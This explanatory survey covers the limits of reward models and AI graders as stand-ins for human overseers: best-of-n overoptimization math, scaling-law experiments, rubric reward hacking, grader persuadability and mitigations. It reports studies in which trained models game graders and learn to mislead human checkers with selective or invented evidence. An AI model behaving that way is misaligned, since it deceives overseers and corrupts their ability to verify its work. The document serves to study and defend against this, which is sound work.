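AI graders may be especially lenient towards ideas written by other models. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that AI graders consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. This is a serious weakness for oversight, where models would produce most of the outputs.

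### Scoring choices by their results

Another way to test research taste is to run the experiments a model chooses and measure what they achieve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight machine learning problems, including selecting training data and making a model resist harmful prompts. Each model proposed an experiment, a separate AI wrote and ran the code, and the model used the results to choose the next experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

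The researchers recruited 24 human experts to attempt the problems under the same conditions, at least two for each, and kept the best human attempt as the baseline. They then compared how much computing a model and the expert needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed / computing the model needed

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing as the expert. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while one by an expert cost $9,123, mostly salary.

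This result is compatible with the poor scores on TASTE because the tasks differ. On TasteVal, a model that chooses a bad experiment gets a bad result and can try something else. On TASTE, it has to choose from the text alone, and its choice is scored against somebody's opinion. TasteVal also supplies the problem, so it does not test whether a model can identify which problems are worth solving. The TASTE researchers considered whether the problem was worth solving when they scored proposals.

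The models' success on TasteVal depended partly on having a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

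A language model checked 540 of the models' final submissions against the published literature and found no entirely new component in any of them. It found none in the human submissions either.

TasteVal also tests how well models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same attempt. The researchers reran 24 experiments nine times each to measure how much scores vary by chance, which limits how accurate forecasts can be. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy this variation would allow.

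### Poor judgment or poor prediction

A model could score 50% on TASTE and still choose better projects than the researchers whose preferences it failed to predict. Nobody carried out the projects in the 92 pairs, so nobody knows which proposals were better. The researchers could share mistaken views about what works, just as two conference committees could agree on the wrong papers.

Some of the errors do show poor judgment. A model is unreliable by any standard if its preference changes when the proposals swap places or when a prompt mentions reviewers. Approving a plan that cannot test its own hypothesis is also a mistake, whatever the overseer's tastes, if the experts labelled the plan correctly.

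Other results suggest that models fail to use relevant judgments they can already make. Baig and colleagues asked five models to predict which proposal in each pair researchers would prefer and, separately, to judge which was more important and which was more novel. The models' predictions correlated with their judgments of importance at 0.56 to 0.83, but those judgments had little connection with the researchers' actual preferences. Their judgments of novelty correlated with those preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, yet hardly influenced the predictions. Picking the proposal that the model judged more novel might have predicted the preferences better, but this pattern was found afterwards in 92 pairs and needs testing on new ones.

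Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa found a similar gap in novelty ratings in *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026). Models gave reasons much like those of human experts, but then too often rated the work "medium novel". The researchers improved performance by 22.3% by reading a verdict from the model's internal state during its reasoning and using that verdict to guide the final answer.

Asking models to predict an expert's judgment instead of giving their own has had mixed effects. In the novelty tests, asking which idea the reviewers had found novel made every grader more accurate than the study's standard prompt did on pairs that included generated ideas. On TASTE, the 19 models averaged 52% both when they predicted a researcher's preference and when they gave their own, but Opus 5 scored 51% when predicting and 62% when giving its own. Without examples, the models had almost no information about the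 individual researcher on which to base a prediction.

Researchers could separate judgment from prediction by carrying out a random sample of the proposals and comparing the results with both the experts' preferences and the models' own. At two people and four months per project, even 20 projects would take more than 13 person-years. The researchers would also need a way to decide which results mattered most, which might again require expert verdicts.

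A lab choosing its own research needs good judgment, and where results are quick and measurable, it can train models on those results. But a predictor that stands in for an overseer has to match the overseer's verdict even when the overseer is wrong. If the dam engineer always rejects a sound but unfamiliar method of testing soil, a model with better engineering judgment would approve the report and so fail to predict the engineer's verdict.

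## Training an AI against a predicted verdict

When an AI earns reward for a high predicted verdict, an output can score well either because the overseer would approve of it or because the predictor overrates it. Training reinforces both kinds of output, so a predictor that is accurate on ordinary cases can be much less accurate on the trained AI's outputs.

### Picking the best of 1,000

Suppose the dam operator's AI drafts 1,000 reports and submits the one with the highest predicted rating. Let X be a draft's true score, meaning the rating the engineer would give it after a full day, and let the predictor output X + Z, where Z is its error. X and Z are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. This predictor rates the better of two random drafts higher 75% of the time.

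The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. Predicted scores have variance 2, so the winning prediction averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. To find how much of that is real, take the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for the expected true score behind a prediction p, which simplifies here because both means are 0:

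E[X | p] = p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the true scores and the predictor's errors have equal variances, the winning draft's true score is half its predicted score, or about 2.3. A perfect predictor would have found a draft scoring 3.2. The predictor's errors average zero across all the drafts, but it overrates the winner by about 2.3 points because drafts it overrates are more likely to win.

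Errors like these reduce the benefit of picking the draft with the highest predicted score, but choosing from more drafts still helps because the winner's true score tends to rise with its predicted score. Rare large errors, however, can make choosing from more drafts harmful. Suppose one draft in 1,000 has a long appendix of irrelevant but official-looking drilling records, and that such a draft always gets the top predicted score despite having an average true score of 0.

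| Drafts to choose from | Winner's true score without the appendix problem | Chance that no draft has the appendix | Winner's expected true score with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 99% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 90% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 37% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.005% | 0.00 |

The operator would do best with a few hundred drafts at most, and with 10,000 would do no better than picking at random. Yet the appendix lowers the predictor's accuracy on random pairs by only 0.05 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary test to detect.

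Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this as a formula. Rank all possible outputs by predicted score, and let Q(u) be the average true score at rank u, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. The best of N outputs then has an expected true score of

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

The weight N × u^(N−1) moves towards the top as N grows. With 1,000 outputs, half the winners come from the top 0.07% of predicted scores. We can learn almost nothing about Q in that region from average accuracy.

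Whether more selection keeps improving the result depends on how common extreme errors are. Gui and colleagues show that it does if true scores have an upper limit and errors are normal and independent of them. If large errors are somewhat more common, following a Laplace distribution, the improvement levels off. If they are much more common, the winner's true score eventually falls back to the average, because a huge score is then most likely due to a single huge error. Normal errors can also do harm if they are largest for the worst outputs. In one such simulation, selection eventually made the result worse even though the predictor ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

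Some errors do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a reward model that reverses the order of the best outputs with one that reverses the order of the worst. Errors among the best outputs can look harmless under light optimization, but the trained AI's performance collapses as optimization continues.

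### The overoptimization experiments

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on this problem at OpenAI in 2022. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to measure whether the answers really improved.

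They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, as with the dam drafts. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes higher-scoring answers. To measure how far optimization had gone, the researchers used KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of the language model's answers before and after. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

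best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors erode that gain. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the small reward model's score kept rising. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

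Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed close to chance. Independent noise could not by itself explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to optimization producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

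*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the basic design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They found that the best achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional, doubling it would require raising M to the fourth power, for instance from 30 comparisons to 810,000.

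The same pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. An overseer's occasional lapses may therefore matter less than consistent mistakes, which more labels from the same overseer would only reinforce.

Tests with real reward models and checkable answers are more reassuring, at least under light selection. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct at least as often as the average answer. The other six combinations involved writing code. One reward model did best when choosing between two programs, and its choices were correct 5.9 percentage points less often when it chose from 32. Another reward model's choices from 32 programs were correct 17.1 points less often than random choices.

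Choosing from 32 answers is very mild optimization, though. Gui and colleagues point out that a curve still rising at the end of a test may fall beyond that point. In the dam example, a set of 32 drafts would include one with the misleading appendix only about 3% of the time.

### How accurate reward models are

The 75% accuracy in the dam example is close to what real reward models achieve. *DualEval* (2026) tested two of them on pairs of answers where people had clearly preferred one answer to the other.

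| Type of question | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Guessing would score 50%, and leaving out ties removed some of the hardest pairs. These labels are also ordinary preferences, not considered verdicts. On the confident expert preferences in the TASTE test, the best language model scored 60%.

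Reward models also handle differences between people poorly. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on 1,097 examples where the right response depended on a stated preference. The best model picked it from the candidates 49.27% of the time. So a reward model trained on many people's preferences may be a poor guide to what a particular engineer would approve.

### Fooling the predictor and fooling the overseer

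A bad dam report can earn a high predicted verdict in two ways. It might exploit the predictor in a way the engineer would see through, as the draft with the irrelevant appendix did. Or it might mislead the engineer too, in which case the predictor has correctly predicted a wrong verdict.

Developers can show an AI's output to the overseer to detect whether it exploits the predictor. But if the output misleads the overseer, the real verdict will match the prediction and the check will miss the problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this mismatch between labels and what people actually want, because they treat the gold model as right by definition.

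*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar division among AI graders that use a rubric, a written list of criteria. The researchers trained an AI against one grader and checked its outputs with three advanced graders from other model families. Some of the undeserved reward came from the training grader counting criteria as met when the others did not. A stronger training grader greatly reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

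The rest came from gaps in the rubric. Graders using the rubric preferred the trained AI, while graders judging overall quality without a rubric preferred the original. An engineer who always works from the same checklist could have the same problem.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, shows that training can teach models to mislead people. The researchers trained language models on human feedback in the usual way, without asking them to deceive anyone, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. People approved the models' answers more often after training, though the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by about 18 points on programming problems. On the reading questions, the models had learned to defend wrong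 answers with selective or invented evidence.

A full day's review would catch some of what a person misses in ten minutes. But the models in that study were small, and a more capable AI could produce errors that take longer to find. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail once models could deliberately manipulate the reward model. They thought the models of 2022 could not yet do this. Developers now measure how often their models reason about how they will be graded.

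### Checking an answer after seeing it

People can also mislead themselves when they check an AI's work. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, with a warning that such answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

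Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. A $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. The research helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer without checking it.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and were also right 73% of the time on average. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 for the people who had seen the answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the results suggest that seeing the answer first moved the accuracy of both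 strong and weak researchers closer to GPT-4's.

Seeing a predicted verdict might influence overseers in the same way, shifting their considered verdict towards the prediction. Giving them more time might not solve this, because the participants' extra research made them more confident in what they had already read. However, the experiment tested an AI's answers to factual questions, and people might be more suspicious of a forecast of their own opinion.

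An operator can easily hide the forecast from the engineer, but not the report's recommendation, because the engineer has to assess the report. The engineer could instead work out a safe water level from the raw data before opening the report. Showing the engineer the case for both sides may also help. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read AI-written arguments for both answers did better on the questions the AI got wrong, though not significantly better overall.

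### Advocacy and paperwork

AI graders can also be swayed by how a case is presented. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four language models argue 15 appeal cases that had divided the real judges. For each case, twenty AI graders, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, read an argument for each side and gave a decision.

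The stronger advocate won about 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the grader. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. Swapping the order of the two arguments changed between 11% and 58% of the results. The grader whose results changed most often had seemed to be one of the hardest to persuade, probably because it was choosing almost at random and the quality of the arguments made little difference.

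A good overseer should respond to a better argument, and advocates did win slightly more often when Suttle and Lillis gave them the arguments from the real case. These cases had no agreed answer, so nobody could say exactly how much influence was too much. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of them. But neither graduate ranked GPT-4o last among the advocates, while the AI graders consistently found it the least persuasive. The graders seem to have responded to something that the graduates did not value, and an AI in training could learn to produce more of it.

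Presenting good work in more detail can also count against it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI graders to check restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others with up to eight steps describing how an assistant had supposedly verified each requirement. The recommendations and the customer reviews used as evidence stayed the same.

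The graders rejected more than 99% of the wrong recommendations with or without an explanation. But they also rejected 39% of the correct ones without an explanation and 60% with the most elaborate version. That rate rose from 58% to 96% for the worst grader, from Alibaba's Qwen family, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Many graders wrote that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews reduced the Qwen model's wrong rejections from 96% to 65%, but longer explanations still led it and two other graders to reject more correct recommendations.

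The results show that the same work can get a different verdict when only the accompanying explanation changes. An AI trained against such a grader would learn to write whatever kind of explanation gets approved, which might mean leaving out steps that a human reviewer would want to see. Every error in this test was visible in the reviews, so the results don't show that elaborate explanations are harmless when an error is hidden.

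*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this kind of learning by planting known biases in an AI grader and observing how training exploits them. When developers don't know the biases in advance, they can compare two graders' scores over time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the AI every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family. If the training grader's scores rise while the other's fall, the AI is probably exploiting the training grader. This comparison would not reveal a weakness that both graders share.

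### Fresh verdicts on the trained AI's outputs

The most direct remedy is to collect careful verdicts on what the trained AI produces and retrain the predictor on them. In the dam example, when the AI chooses from 1,000 drafts, it picks one with the misleading appendix 63% of the time. If the engineer reviewed the drafts it picked from ten separate batches, they would almost certainly find the problem. Reviewing ten ordinary drafts would take the same 50 hours but would have only a 1% chance of including one with the appendix.

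Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much fresh verdicts might help. If developers replace the reward model at regular intervals, dividing the distance d into k equal stages, the final score becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single stage is βd log k. At the distance where the single-stage score peaks, it equals βd, so three stages would give βd(1 + log 3), or about 2.1 times as much. The paper did not test this prediction. It assumes that α and β stay the same after each replacement and that the distances add up, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages. Fresh verdicts also don't remove the loss from independent noise that α already reflects.

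The scaling results of Aouad and colleagues give another reason to choose carefully which outputs to review, because the benefit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, and an overseer who spent five hours on each would need 1.5 million hours. Their theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing which outputs are good, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from verdicts on the AI's highest-scoring outputs.

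Fresh verdicts help only if the overseer can see what is wrong with the AI's outputs. If the AI has learned to mislead people who judge an output for ten minutes, more ten-minute verdicts will teach the predictor to approve the same misleading outputs. To reach a better verdict, the overseer needs more time, better information or a rival AI that points out the flaw.

### Cautious predictors and limits on optimization

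Estimating a predictor's uncertainty could reduce the need for fresh verdicts. Developers can train several predictors, average their scores, and subtract a penalty when the scores differ. Suppose three predictors give the draft with the misleading appendix scores of 9, 8 and 1, and give an honest draft 4, 4 and 3. The misleading draft has the higher average, 6.0 against 3.7. If the penalty is the standard deviation of each draft's scores, the misleading draft falls to 1.6 and the honest draft to 3.1. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such methods reduced overoptimization. However, the penalty would have been zero if all three predictors had given the misleading draft a 9.

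*Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects answers to each question according to how the high predicted scores are distributed. But that distribution can't show whether the high scores are deserved. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict which reward models needed a limit on selection, a simple measure of the spread of high scores did worse than guessing. Checking how often the top-scoring answers were correct worked very well, but it requires verdicts on those answers. The reward model's ordinary accuracy on pairs worked almost as well, so it can still be a useful warning sign, though not a guarantee.

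Limiting optimization is simpler. In the dam example, choosing from 100 drafts instead of 1,000 would raise the expected true score from 0.84 to 1.60. Gui and colleagues tested such a limit on real data, using half the data to set the maximum number of answers to choose from and the other half to measure the effect. In the six combinations where top-scoring answers did worse than average, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was under one point because most needed no limit.

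In reinforcement learning, developers often penalise the AI for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not produce better answers at a given distance. The penalty may also fail if extreme errors are common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that best-of-n selection avoids a severe failure that is possible under a KL penalty. Best-of-n can only choose from outputs the original AI produces, whereas training with the penalty can make a few hugely overrated outputs more common while keeping the AI close to the original on average.

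A limit also prevents some real improvement when the predictor is sound. Without the appendix problem, stopping at 100 drafts would lower the winner's true score from 2.29 to 1.77. An operator would have to review some of the winners to know whether the limit helped.

### Sending cases to people

Sending uncertain cases to the engineer works only if the predictor is uncertain about the cases it is likely to get wrong. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the Qwen model's reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so no confidence threshold could usefully separate the two. The gap was larger for Google's Gemma model, which averaged 75.6 for wrong rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances. An operator would therefore have to test whether each grader's confidence is lower when it is wrong, and repeat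 the test on the trained AI's outputs.

Needless rejections also use up the engineer's time, which the grader is supposed to save. If the operator sent every rejected report to the engineer, the average grader in that experiment would send 390 of every 1,000 sound reports without explanations and 600 with elaborate ones. At five hours per report, the extra 210 reports would take the engineer more than 1,000 hours.

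Training an AI to get high predicted verdicts makes it riskier to send only the uncertain cases to a person. The AI will tend to find outputs for which the predictor gives a high verdict with high confidence but is wrong, and no one would review them. The engineer should therefore also review some of the reports with the highest predicted ratings, along with a random sample of the rest.
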